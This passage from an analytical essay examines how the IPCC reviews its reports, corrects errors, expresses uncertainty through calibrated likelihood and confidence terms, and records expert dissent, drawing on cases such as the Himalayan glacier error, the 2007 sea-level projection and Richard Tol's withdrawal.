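In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chairman asked the InterAcademy Council to examine the panel's procedures. The council appointed a committee of 12, including the ozone chemist Mario Molina, and more than 400 people sent it their views. External reviewers, including Paul Crutzen, also reviewed the committee's report, but the council kept the draft and the review confidential. Outsiders can therefore check less about the council's examination of the IPCC than about the IPCC's own reports.

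The committee judged the assessment process successful overall. Its main proposals on review aimed to have the review editors use their full authority. Soon after the comments arrived, the editors would summarize the most important issues. The authors would reply to those in detail and to other substantive comments briefly, but would not reply to corrections of style. Under this system, Saltz's contradiction would have been more likely to stand out from a few hundred other comments.

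At Kampala in 2011, the panel decided that a revised guidance note for review editors took adequate account of these proposals, and raised the maximum number of editors per chapter to four. It let working groups choose whether to keep reviewers' names public or make the review anonymous. By 2013 its rules also called for authors in different working groups to cross-check material relevant to both groups. An older edition of the rules, in the National Academies Press' *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication*, had no such provision. Such a cross-check would have given Kaser an official way to object.

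Choosing authors from the region being assessed had also narrowed the expertise available. *Asia* (Cruz, Harasawa and colleagues, 2007) lists ten coordinating and lead authors, all from Asian countries or Russia. Only one of its contributing authors, an Australian, came from elsewhere. The committee recommended bringing in experts from outside a region when they had something essential to add, and the IPCC wrote this into its rules.

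The IPCC followed only part of the committee's advice on sources. It now rules out blogs and broadcasts, and generally newspapers and magazines. The committee also wanted authors to flag sources that had not been peer reviewed, but the 2013 rules put all sources in the reference section and don't require authors to mark any of them. These rules would have excluded the article in *Down to Earth* but allowed the WWF report that the authors actually cited, provided they had checked its quality.

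The committee accepted that its proposals would not make the review truly independent. The co-chairs responsible for preparing a working group's volume also choose its review editors. A separate body could appoint the editors, as at the US National Research Council, but the committee wasn't sure which scientific organisation had the standing and capacity to do this for the IPCC. The 2013 rules kept the old arrangement, and one of the review editors is normally a member of the Bureau that selected the authors. This is a weakness, but independent editors might not have caught the glacier claim either. The Asia chapter's reviewers had already raised the objections, but nobody had both the time and the authority to insist on an answer.

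The IPCC's new protocol for handling errors filled a gap that the glacier affair had exposed. Anyone can report a suspected mistake to the IPCC's secretariat. The current leaders of the working group then consult the chapter's authors. If they cannot agree on whether there is an error or how to fix it, the case can go to a committee of at least three experts who did not work on the chapter. The IPCC posts any correction on its website.

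### The Dutch audit

While the InterAcademy Council examined procedures, the PBL Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency's *Assessing an IPCC assessment* (2010) checked the report's claims. Agency staff investigated the basis for 32 summary statements about regional impacts in eight chapters of the volume that contained the glacier error. They found nothing that would undermine the main conclusions, though the volume did not always explain the basis for those conclusions clearly enough. Insurance Journal (2010) reported other mistakes in the volume, including an exaggerated figure for how much of the Netherlands lies below sea level.

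PBL also found that the summaries singled out the most important negative impacts, an approach governments had agreed to, and recommended that the next report cover the full range of impacts. Martin Parry, who had co-chaired the working group, rejected this. In Scientific American's *Few fishy facts found in climate report*, he asked whether the summaries should have emphasised trivial positive impacts when the main projected ones were all negative. He is right that a very short summary must leave things out. But a government planning for its own region also needs to know about the benefits and the uncertainties, and a list of harms can give it a distorted picture even if every statement is accurate.

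The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., a frequent critic of the IPCC, thought the audit was valuable overall, but he also wrote that PBL was obviously wrong about hurricane losses in the United States (Pielke 2010). If he is right, a second team of experts missed a mistake even though they were looking for mistakes.

Even so, the audit is some evidence of how often unsound statements pass review. According to a summary published by IISD, a sustainable-development institute, none of the 32 statements contained a significant error. But the sample had already passed review, so it can't show how many bad statements reviewers stopped or how good the first drafts were. It also consisted of summary statements, which more people read and check than page 493. The IPCC's headline conclusions therefore deserve more trust than a sentence in the body of a regional chapter.

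### Errors that reviewers share with authors

The reviewers of the Asia chapter found a contradiction, a missing body of research and a claim without proper references. Attentive readers and specialists who know the literature can catch faults like these, but reviewers have much more trouble catching a mistake they make themselves. The IPCC draws its reviewers largely from the same research communities as its authors, and it also sends the second draft to other chapters' authors. If a similar panel had reviewed an assessment of stomach ulcer research in 1975, it would probably have approved a chapter that blamed excess acid, and might have objected to any discussion of bacteria.

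Yale Climate Connections mentioned a possible example from climate science. Research in early 2010 suggested that the models behind the IPCC's projections had overestimated how much plant growth would increase as carbon built up in the air. If so, the long-term temperature projections might have been one degree Celsius too low. A reviewer who relied on the same models could have missed the error even after reading the draft carefully.

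The IPCC's error protocol applies only to mistakes the authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. Anything scientists learn afterwards has to wait for the next assessment.

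## Calibrated language for uncertainty

Most claims that survive review are still uncertain, so assessment bodies also have to tell readers how confident they are in each one. Everyday words are too imprecise for this. One scientist may call something "likely" at 60% and another only at 90%, and a minister who reads both will not notice the difference. The IPCC therefore gives its authors a short list of terms and defines them in advance.

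### Guidance for successive reports

Richard Moss and the climatologist Stephen Schneider wrote the first such guidance in 2000, for the IPCC's 2001 report. *Reducing Doubt About Uncertainty* (Moss, 2011) quotes one of their starting questions, which was how scientists could describe uncertainty better so that slight disagreements were not "equated with purely speculative concerns". They proposed five levels of confidence, each representing a range of probabilities that a statement was correct. For instance, "low confidence" meant 5% to 33%, and "high confidence" meant 67% to 95%. The volume on physical science used a separate set of words for likelihood.

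For the 2007 report, the IPCC (2005) issued new notes to help authors treat uncertainty consistently, but the working groups still applied them differently. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2017), the volume on physical science predominantly used likelihood, while the volume on impacts combined likelihood with confidence. The false claim about Himalayan glaciers confused the two scales. It called the "likelihood" of their disappearing "very high", a term from the confidence scale, so readers could not look up the probability the authors meant.

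In July 2010, participants at a meeting in California agreed on a single scheme for expressing uncertainty in all three volumes. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets it out in four pages. The note also responds to the InterAcademy Council's complaint that the 2007 report assigned high confidence to some vague or thinly supported statements. The IPCC urged authors to follow the note, although it never went through the panel's formal review.

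The IPCC kept the same scales for its sixth round of reports, which began in 2021 with the volume on physical science. *Financial climate risk* (2024), a review of research on climate change and finance, mentions one addition, a 2020 guideline on how authors should use the word "risk".

### Evidence, agreement and confidence

Under the 2010 scheme, authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate agreement as low, medium or high. What they do next depends on the combination:

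- With robust evidence and high agreement, they state a level of confidence or a probability.
- With only one of the two, they do the same if they can, and otherwise print the two ratings.
- With limited evidence and low agreement, they just print the ratings.

The five confidence levels are very low, low, medium, high and very high. Confidence increases with evidence and agreement, but no formula sets the level, and two teams may rate the same combination differently. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore want each chapter to contain a "traceable account", which describes the evidence and how the authors reasoned from it. The Dutch auditors had found such explanations missing in parts of the 2007 report. A traceable account is more useful than the label to anyone checking a warning, because another expert can identify any step that is wrong.

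The evidence and agreement ratings overlap. Consistent results count towards the evidence rating and also tend to make scientists agree, so a finding can score well on both for the same reason. The scheme also has no way to discount agreement based on a shared mistake, such as the one experts once made about the cause of stomach ulcers.

Because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down a private estimate of the uncertainty before the discussion starts. They also warn that experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty, which comes from not fully understanding how a system works. This is good advice, but a reader who sees "high confidence" in a report can't tell whether the team followed it.

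### The likelihood scale

Authors use the likelihood scale when they can estimate a probability from observations, models or the views of experts.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
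| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Besides the seven main terms, authors may use "extremely likely", "more likely than not" and "extremely unlikely" when appropriate. The ranges overlap, so anything very likely is also likely, and an author who calls a disaster "unlikely" has only ruled out probabilities above a third. *Words or Numbers?* (2025), an experiment on how expressing probabilities in words or numbers affects decisions, used 25% for "unlikely". The definition also allows 2%, and the difference would matter greatly to a city deciding whether to build a flood barrier. But the 2010 note tells authors to give a narrower range, or the whole probability distribution, when they know enough to do so.

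Likelihood is the estimated probability of an outcome, and confidence is how much the authors trust that estimate. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times can have very high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%, while someone who has never seen the coin may say 50% only because they have no idea. The IPCC's guidance note forbids authors to use "about as likely as not" to express that lack of knowledge. It also says that they should have high or very high confidence before they assign a likelihood, and that they then don't need to state the confidence level. "Very likely" without a confidence level in a recent IPCC report should therefore mean that the authors estimated the probability at 90% or more and had at least high confidence in the estimate.

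### From "discernible" to "unequivocal"

The IPCC's best-known finding is that people are warming the climate. Its wording has changed in every major report since 1995.

| Report | Finding | Defined meaning of the term |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate | None |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases are likely to have caused most of the warming of the last 50 years | 66–90% in that report |
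| 2007 | Greenhouse gases from human activity very likely caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | Above 90% |
| 2013 | Human influence is extremely likely to have been the dominant cause of warming since the mid-20th century | 95–100% |
| 2021 | Human influence has unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | None; a statement of fact |

The 2013 report was the first of the major assessment reports to use the 2010 scheme. Its evidence was robust because it came from several sources: temperature records, the physics of greenhouse gases, and model runs that reproduced the recent warming only when they included human emissions. Agreement was also high. Because researchers could estimate how much of a measured rise was due to people, the report could also give a probability, "extremely likely".

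In 2021 the IPCC used another of the note's provisions, which lets authors drop the qualifier and state a fact when the evidence is overwhelming. Plain statements of fact are easier to communicate. In AFP's *To counter climate denial, UN scientists must be 'clear' about human role*, the IPCC's chairman, Jim Skea, called the finding on the human role in climate change a "very simple conclusion" that the panel must keep emphasising.

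The claim in the table changed along with the term, so the rise from about 66% to 100% does not show increasing confidence in a single claim. In 2013 the IPCC said that people had caused most of the warming over a certain period, whereas its 2021 sentence says only that people have caused warming, without saying how much. A separate estimate, with its own uncertainty, gives the amount. People had probably warmed the surface by 0.8 to 1.3 degrees Celsius since the late nineteenth century, with a best estimate of 1.07 degrees, almost exactly the warming that scientists had observed. Anyone comparing terms across reports first has to check that the statements match.

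### How readers interpret the words

Defining "very likely" as 90% or more doesn't help if readers take it to mean 70%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested this on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, aged 18 to 71, 60% of them students. Each read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, some slightly altered, and estimated the probability its authors had intended.

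The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups. A control group saw only the words. A second group could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. A third saw the official range printed beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range within the official one. The next table combines the first two groups, whose sentences contained no numbers, and separately combines the last two, whose sentences did.

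| Term | IPCC definition | Median reading, words alone | Median reading, words with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the terms appeared without numbers, readers interpreted them as probabilities closer to 50% than the official definitions. One in four read "very likely" in a sentence about past temperatures as less than 70%, and Budescu and colleagues found it hard to believe that the authors had meant anything so low. Access to the definitions helped only a little. Putting numbers in the sentence itself helped more, cutting the share of estimates outside the official ranges from 53% to 41%.

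Readers misjudged "very unlikely" the most. Half of those who saw only words estimated the probability at a third or more, and even with numbers the median estimate was well above the official limit of 10%. Confusing double negatives probably don't explain the result. Some of the altered sentences contained them, such as a statement that heat waves were "very unlikely" not to become more frequent, but the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

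This error will tend to make people underestimate the chance of a disaster that the IPCC calls very likely and overestimate the chance of one that it calls very unlikely. One of the "very unlikely" sentences in the experiment was about a large, abrupt change in the Atlantic ocean circulation.

Budescu and other colleagues then repeated the test around the world and published the results in 2014. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarizes them. The researchers collected almost 11,000 valid responses to eight IPCC sentences, from 25 samples in 17 languages. They randomly assigned people to see either the words with the IPCC's table of definitions or the words with the range printed beside them. In every sample, people took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that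 the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Printing the range doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms and made interpretations more similar across languages.

Budescu thinks the IPCC should always print a range beside the term, which seems right because the range adds only a few characters and worked in every sample. He would also redraw the boundaries of the terms to match ordinary usage. When he and his colleagues tried this on the Australian and British responses, about 40% fitted the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. This second proposal has greater drawbacks, because "very likely" would no longer mean the same thing in the next report as it did in 2007, and a wider range gives officials less information.

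Neither experiment tested the officials for whom the IPCC writes. Some of these officials have worked with its terms for years and may understand them better than the Illinois volunteers did, though the politicians they brief may not.

### How consistently authors use the scales

Authors can misuse the terms as well. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* examines how authors applied and interpreted the 2010 scheme in the three special reports that followed the fifth assessment. It notes earlier criticism that authors had applied the scheme inconsistently in the fifth assessment, and that the differences between its three scales (evidence and agreement, confidence, and likelihood) remained unclear. The IPCC had not updated the scheme in response.

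However, *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), which draws on IPCC statements labelled by confidence, cites Janzwood's evidence that authors across chapters and reports have widely adopted the confidence scale. It also describes the statements as "coherently labeled", which seems generous given the criticism Janzwood reports, because authors who use the same term may mean different things by it.

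Studies that count terms in finished reports cannot show how reliable the confidence labels are. Each chapter team assesses different research, so one team's "high confidence" and another's "medium" may reflect either better evidence or bolder authors. To find out which, someone would have to have several teams assess the same studies independently, then compare the levels they chose. If the teams often differed by two levels, a "high confidence" label in a report would depend as much on the team as on the climate evidence.

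### Unlikely and very severe outcomes

A government cannot ignore an outcome just because it is improbable. Suppose one flood has a 50% chance and would cost a city $1 billion, while another has a 2% chance and would cost $100 billion. The expected loss is $500 million from the first and $2 billion from the second. Mastrandrea and colleagues make the same point without the arithmetic, and encourage authors to describe the tails of a distribution, the improbable outcomes at either end.

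The scheme makes it hard to give probabilities for catastrophes. Authors should assign a likelihood only when they have high or very high confidence, and scientists often understand the worst outcomes least. For example, nobody has observed a collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. Authors therefore often give only a level of confidence or a pair of ratings for the events where officials would most like a probability.

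Assessment bodies usually fall back on the term "low confidence", which readers can easily mistake for "unlikely". It means that the evidence is limited or that experts disagree, and the outcome may be probable or improbable. For example, if experts know almost nothing about whether an ice sheet will collapse this century, they can have low confidence both that it will and that it won't. These outcomes can't both be unlikely, because one of them must happen.

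The IPCC's changing definitions make it easy to mistake confidence for probability. In Moss and Schneider's scheme, "low confidence" meant a probability of 5% to 33%, and in the 2007 report it meant about a two in ten chance of being correct. Under the 2010 note, confidence should no longer be interpreted as a probability, but the five terms stayed the same. An official who learned them in 2007 would now misread them. *Financial climate risk* also describes the confusion that can arise when low confidence is paired with a very high or very low likelihood.

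In 2007 and again in 2013, the IPCC called an abrupt collapse or transition of the Atlantic circulation this century very unlikely, meaning a chance of 10% at most. In 2021 it expressed medium confidence that there would be no abrupt collapse before 2100. The IPCC had become less sure, but the new wording gives no probability, so readers cannot tell whether the IPCC would now put the risk at 8% or 25%.

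An assessment can also leave out a poorly understood danger. The 2007 report projected sea-level rise of up to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but this excluded any rapid change in the flow of the ice sheets, which it judged too poorly understood to estimate. The report explained the exclusion and declined to give an upper bound, but 59 centimetres was still the highest number in the table, and a hurried reader could take it for the worst case.

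In 2021 the IPCC described low-likelihood, high-impact storylines, which are physically consistent accounts of how a severe outcome could come about. For a world with very high emissions, it projected a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. It added a storyline in which Antarctic ice shelves break up early, the ice behind them becomes unstable, and Greenland also loses ice faster than projected. In that case the sea could rise by nearly 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150. The IPCC had low confidence in these figures but could not rule them out.

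Planners can test their plans against a storyline. Even without knowing its probability, a port's engineers can work out what 2 metres of sea-level rise would do to the port and how early they would need to notice the ice shelves breaking up. Publishing a storyline is also more honest than publishing a table that stops at 59 centimetres. But almost anything physically possible "cannot be ruled out", so a treasury given ten such storylines has no way to rank them.

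The label "low-likelihood" is also unfortunate because it covers outcomes whose probability, according to the 2021 report's glossary, may be low or simply "not well known". It therefore groups improbability with ignorance, which readers have just learned to distinguish.

Storylines also depend on existing research into the danger. Modern Diplomacy's *IPCC’s Next Assessment Needs to Tackle the Complexities of Catastrophic Risk* (2024) argues that IPCC authors may lack the language to discuss catastrophic and existential risks, and quotes researchers who found that the literature poorly defines and analyses the high end of climate risk. If so, better terms will help little until there is more research to apply them to. An expert meeting on high-impact events and tipping points could at least bring the relevant scientists together, but governments put off a decision on holding one at the session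 that approved the outlines for the seventh round of reports, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements*.

### Calibrated words and calibrated forecasts

Forecasters use "calibrated" in another sense. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for the other probabilities she gives. This depends on her record, so defining her terms is not enough to make her calibrated. She could define "likely" as a probability of 66% or more, use the word consistently for everything she believes is that probable, and still be wrong about half the time.

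To find out whether someone is calibrated, one needs many predictions with stated probabilities and known outcomes, including the embarrassing ones. A common way to score them is the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of predictions, p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Someone who gives ten events a 90% chance each and sees nine of them happen scores 0.09. If only six happen, the score is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. The score also depends on how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. A forecaster who gives every day the average chance of rain may be perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone choose a dry day.

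IPCC findings are harder to score against outcomes than rain forecasts are. Many are about the past or about causes, and no future observation will settle them as clearly. Others apply only if emissions follow a certain path, or refer to the year 2100. The probability ranges are also so wide that if 98 out of 100 "likely" statements turned out to be true, the IPCC would have met its definition of the term while being far too cautious. Statements that rest on the same climate models will also tend to be wrong together, so a hundred of them may amount to only a few independent tests.

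Vaguely defined events are another obstacle. Budescu and colleagues point out that people may disagree about the sentence on the Atlantic circulation because they differ on what counts as a "large abrupt transition" rather than on what "very unlikely" means. They recommend defining the event as precisely as possible, which would also let someone check the prediction later.

The 2010 note tells authors to consider earlier estimates of uncertainty and how they have changed. This is the closest it comes to scorekeeping, but it does not ask anyone to score past statements. Scoring requires defined words, since a statement that the seas "may" rise can never turn out to be wrong. Calibrated language is therefore a procedural marker that the authors committed themselves to a meaning, but it gives an outsider little reason to think that their probabilities are right.

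Scoring forecasts works least well for catastrophes, even with perfect definitions. Suppose a panel gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance of happening within a decade. The chance that none of them happens is 37% if the panel is right, and still 13% if the true figure is 2%. So if the decade passed without any of these disasters, nobody could say with much confidence whether the panel had underestimated the danger by half.

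## Recording disagreement among the experts

A phrase such as "very likely" expresses a single judgement for a team of authors. If two of ten authors think the danger is much greater than their colleagues do, the report may read the same as if all ten had agreed. Outsiders can tell the difference only if the assessment body records dissent.

Experts can disagree in several ways, and some are much easier to see from outside than others:

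- Disagreement in the literature: published studies reach different results. A team can report this without disagreeing about anything itself.
- A minority view among the authors: one or more of them would have written the finding differently. Readers don't learn of this unless somebody tells them.
- A formal note of dissent: the report sets out the view that did not prevail, for instance in a footnote or an annex.
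- Resignation: an author leaves the team or takes their name off the text. Outsiders then know that someone objected, but not whether the objection was any good.

A wide range can accommodate much disagreement among experts. For years the IPCC put climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, at 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. A scientist who privately expected 2 degrees and one who expected 4 could both endorse that range.

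### The IPCC's rule

*Tasks and Responsibilities for Lead Authors, Coordinating Lead Authors, Contributing Authors*, an annex to the IPCC's procedures, requires lead authors to record any view that is "scientifically or technically valid" but that they cannot reconcile with the consensus. Review editors must ensure that the text reflects genuine controversies and that an annex to the report describes any significant scientific differences that remain. The IPCC's 2013 procedures also allow a footnote in its shorter technical papers to record differing views raised in governments' final comments.

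The rule leaves the lead authors to decide which dissenting views are valid, even though those views contradict their own consensus. If they judge validity strictly, they could follow the rule without recording any disagreement. The rule also doesn't require them to report how many experts hold a dissenting view or who those experts are.

The geographer Mike Hulme writes in *Scientific Consensus-seeking* that researchers have paid little systematic attention to how IPCC authors reach a consensus, and he does not count how often they apply the rule. The procedures also allow formal minority reports on the Summaries for Policymakers, but he says these are rare. Disagreement mostly appears in the chapters in milder forms, such as a wide range, a low rating for agreement, or a paragraph contrasting two groups of studies. These describe the literature and seldom reveal a split within the team.

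A record of dissent can give readers very little information. In an early example, John Houghton's foreword to the science volume of the IPCC's first report, published in 1990, acknowledged "a minority of opinions which we have not been able to accommodate". Houghton did not say in that sentence what the opinions were or why the authors rejected them. He went on to call the assessment an authoritative statement of the views of the international scientific community.

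### The ice sheets in the 2007 report

The IPCC's 2007 projection of sea-level rise stopped at 59 centimetres because IPCC experts could not agree on how to estimate rapid changes in the ice sheets. *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) reconstructs the decision from interviews and IPCC documents. In 2001 the IPCC had judged that the West Antarctic ice sheet would be stable until 2100, and gave a very uncertain upper limit for its losses after that. Then parts of the ice sheet began to change much faster than the models predicted. On the Antarctic Peninsula, a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf broke up within about five weeks in 2002, and the glaciers behind it sped up. Some experts thought the changes in West Antarctica were a temporary fluctuation, but many others began to doubt the models.

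According to Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, the authors of the 2007 report had at least four options:

1. They could use the existing ice-sheet models and warn readers about their faults.
2. They could print estimates from several simpler methods and discuss how far to trust each.
3. They could present their figures as a probable lower bound.
4. They could calculate what they understood well, such as the expansion of warming seawater, and make no forecast of changes in the flow of the ice.

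They chose the last of these, with a small allowance for ice continuing to flow at its recent rate. The summary explained that there was no consensus on how large the missing effect might be. As a result, the IPCC published a narrower range for the century than in 2001, with a lower maximum, even though scientists had just learned that ice sheets could change faster than they had thought.

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), blamed the emphasis on consensus for drawing attention to expected outcomes at the expense of extreme ones. Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the working group on physical science, and several colleagues replied in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) that the article was misleading. According to Skeptical Science's summary, they pointed out that the IPCC report had openly stated that there was no consensus on rapid melting.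 Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues answered in *Response* (2008) that people were already quoting the report's figure of 59 centimetres without any of its qualifications.

Solomon's side had a fair case for refusing to invent a number. Several of the report's authors told Brysse's team that they had made the best judgement they could with the information available, and the simpler methods were too new to have been peer reviewed. Their reasons for not calling their figures a probable lower bound are less clear, since that would only have required judging that the ice was more likely to speed up than to slow down.

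Other teams working on the same report did commit themselves on equally uncertain subjects. The working group on impacts, in a chapter of IPCC (2007), had medium confidence that 1 to 4 degrees of warming would melt at least part of the Greenland ice sheet, and possibly the West Antarctic one, over centuries to millennia. It put the resulting sea-level rise at 4 to 6 metres or more. The team that assessed climate sensitivity published the full range of plausible values. So the IPCC's procedures did not force the sea-level team to leave the ice out.

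The authors acknowledged their disagreement and left out the number. Nobody seems to have silenced anyone, and O'Reilly and colleagues' interviewees never mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. New data were the main cause of the trouble, but new writing teams and a new division of the subject among chapters made the uncertainty harder to handle.

But an official learns very little from "no consensus" unless the record also includes what each side thinks. The experts might have been arguing over whether the ice would add 10 centimetres or 20, or whether it would add 10 centimetres or a metre, and the two ranges would require different sea walls. Soon after the report came out, individual scientists published estimates of total sea-level rise as high as 2 metres.

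The climate scientist Judith Curry came to a similar view in *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), a blog post that reproduces much of O'Reilly's paper. She found no "shenanigans" by the scientists, but would have printed every plausible scenario, including rough calculations, with some indication of how likely each was. Curry and Oppenheimer wanted much the same change, although she often criticises the IPCC for overconfidence and he thought it had played down a danger.

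### Whether assessments understate danger

Brysse and her co-authors think the sea-level case is part of a pattern in which scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" by demanding more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones. They suspect the tendency is stronger in groups writing assessments than in individuals.

Their evidence comes from studies that compared the IPCC's projections with later events. The IPCC's 2001 report projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Summer sea ice in the Arctic shrank faster than in any of the models in the 2007 report. None of the projections included the carbon that thawing permafrost could release. The IPCC's first report predicted too much warming, but its later temperature projections were fairly accurate. Its statements about hurricanes were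 slightly more forceful than those of a later panel of ten experts.

Brysse and colleagues attribute the pattern to the value scientists place on restraint. A false alarm can hurt a scientist more than a missed danger. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The rest of the winter was unexpectedly warm and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said it would issue no more such press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios were worse than what the report contained.

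This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only a few quantities, and much of it concerns sea level. The studies also share some data, as Brysse and her co-authors acknowledge in one case. Oppenheimer co-wrote the 2007 article, the 2012 reconstruction and the 2013 paper, and Oreskes co-wrote the last two, so the three should not count as independent opinions.

Some evidence points in the other direction. The false date for the Himalayan glaciers exaggerated a danger, and the Dutch auditors found that the summaries of the 2007 volume on impacts had singled out harms. Brysse and her co-authors mostly discuss the volumes on physical science, so both patterns could be real. It therefore makes more sense for a reader to look for what the IPCC left out of a particular number, and ask whether including it would have made the number larger or smaller. The evidence doesn't justify adding a margin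 to every number.

### Richard Tol's withdrawal

An author can also object that an assessment is too dramatic. Richard Tol, an economist at the University of Sussex, was a coordinating lead author of a chapter on economic sectors in the IPCC's 2014 volume on impacts, and belonged to the team that drafted its Summary for Policymakers. He asked the IPCC to take his name off the summary but kept his post on the chapter. His request became public in March 2014, when governments were meeting in Yokohama to approve the text. Tol complained that the drafts had become too alarmist. He said an early version had presented climate change as a set of risks that people could manage by adapting, while later ones dwelt on disaster.

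The summary kept the economic estimate from Tol's chapter, an annual loss of between 0.2% and 2% of income from roughly 2 degrees of additional warming, with the caveat that the true loss was more likely than not to be greater. His dispute was therefore over emphasis rather than a number. The IPCC's rule on irreconcilable views is little help with such disputes, because two authors can accept every finding in a chapter and still disagree about which ones deserve prominence. A reader of the summary would not have known that Tol had withdrawn, or why.

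Newspapers covered the withdrawal widely, but it gave outsiders little evidence about the science. The summary may have been biased, or Tol may have been wrong. In 2014 the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* corrected his 2009 survey of the economic research, where missing minus signs had turned two estimated losses into gains. A signed note in the summary, giving his reasons and the other authors' reply, would have been more informative than his absence.

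### The Energy Department's report

In 2025 the US Department of Energy published a report written entirely by people who question the prevailing view of climate change. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer to write it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026), he chose them shortly after the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment. The five concluded that warming caused by carbon dioxide might do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good.

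The department released the report on 29 July 2025, the same day the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to rescind its 2009 endangerment finding. The agency had determined in that finding that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, and the finding is the legal foundation of its climate rules. More than 85 scientists and other experts called the report biased and full of errors in a 459-page critique. The US National Academies convened a committee to examine the evidence, and it reported in September 2025 that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that the evidence of harm was now beyond scientific dispute.

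Two campaign groups sued. On 30 January 2026, Judge William Young ruled that the department had violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that requires groups advising the government to hold public meetings and keep open records. The five had met in secret at least 18 times. The department had argued that they were only exchanging facts with an official, and that the case no longer mattered because it had disbanded the group. After the ruling, a spokesman accused the campaigners of trying to silence scientists and said that the report remained in the public record (Volcovici, *U.S. federal court says Energy Department climate group violated law*, Reuters). The repeal of the endangerment finding was then under final review at the White House.

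The ruling was about openness, and a group that meets in secret can still be right. The critique and the National Academies' report are better evidence about the science because they address the scientific claims. But the secrecy and the choice of authors made the team's report less useful as a record of dissent. An assessment written only by dissenters can hide disagreement as thoroughly as a false consensus does. Nobody on this team had the job of defending the majority view, so readers could not see how the five would have answered its best arguments.

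Christy had been a lead author of the IPCC's 2001 report, so critics of the mainstream have sometimes taken part in the usual procedure. In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), the philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue against people who would exclude dissent they consider harmful. Dissent can expose hidden assumptions and errors. Some of it does damage, but they think nobody has found a reliable way to identify which. Bad faith is hard to prove, and honest critics may also lack the usual credentials or ignore a field's conventions. If they are right, it is safer to make dissenters state their case where others can answer it than to judge their motives.

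### Should an assessment aim for consensus?

One argument for consensus is that a joint statement gives officials something to act on. An official who receives five incompatible expert opinions has to decide which expert to believe, and governments set up assessment bodies to avoid that problem. Even Oppenheimer's 2007 article, which Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* reproduced at length, credits the IPCC's first report with helping to bring about negotiations on a climate treaty. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chairman, wanted to bring order to what he saw as chaos in the public's understanding of climate science, and Hulme thinks the panel largely succeeded.

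Another, more philosophical argument, which Hulme describes without endorsing, is that experts who apply the same rules of reasoning to the same evidence should reach the same conclusion. If they don't, either they haven't tried hard enough to resolve their differences or their personal values have affected the result. Many of the IPCC's critics share this assumption and treat a single dissenter as proof that the science is unsound, so a body that publishes minority views gives its opponents material to quote.

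Competent people can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. In a 2018 experiment that Hulme cites, 29 teams of researchers analysed the same football data to test whether referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. If the organisers had insisted on a single answer, readers would have missed how much the result depended on the method.

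Hulme takes another objection from the philosophers John Beatty and Alfred Moore, who warned in 2010 that a group required to agree may protect its authority by agreeing too early. The geneticists who hid their differences over radiation in 1956 did something like this. Other critics of consensus think that visible minority views can increase a body's authority, because they show that it gave everyone a fair hearing. They often compare assessments to courts, which can decide by majority and publish dissenting opinions without losing their power. The comparison supports publishing the split but not treating the majority view as correct, because a vote can settle what the law requires in a case but not how fast an ice sheet will move.

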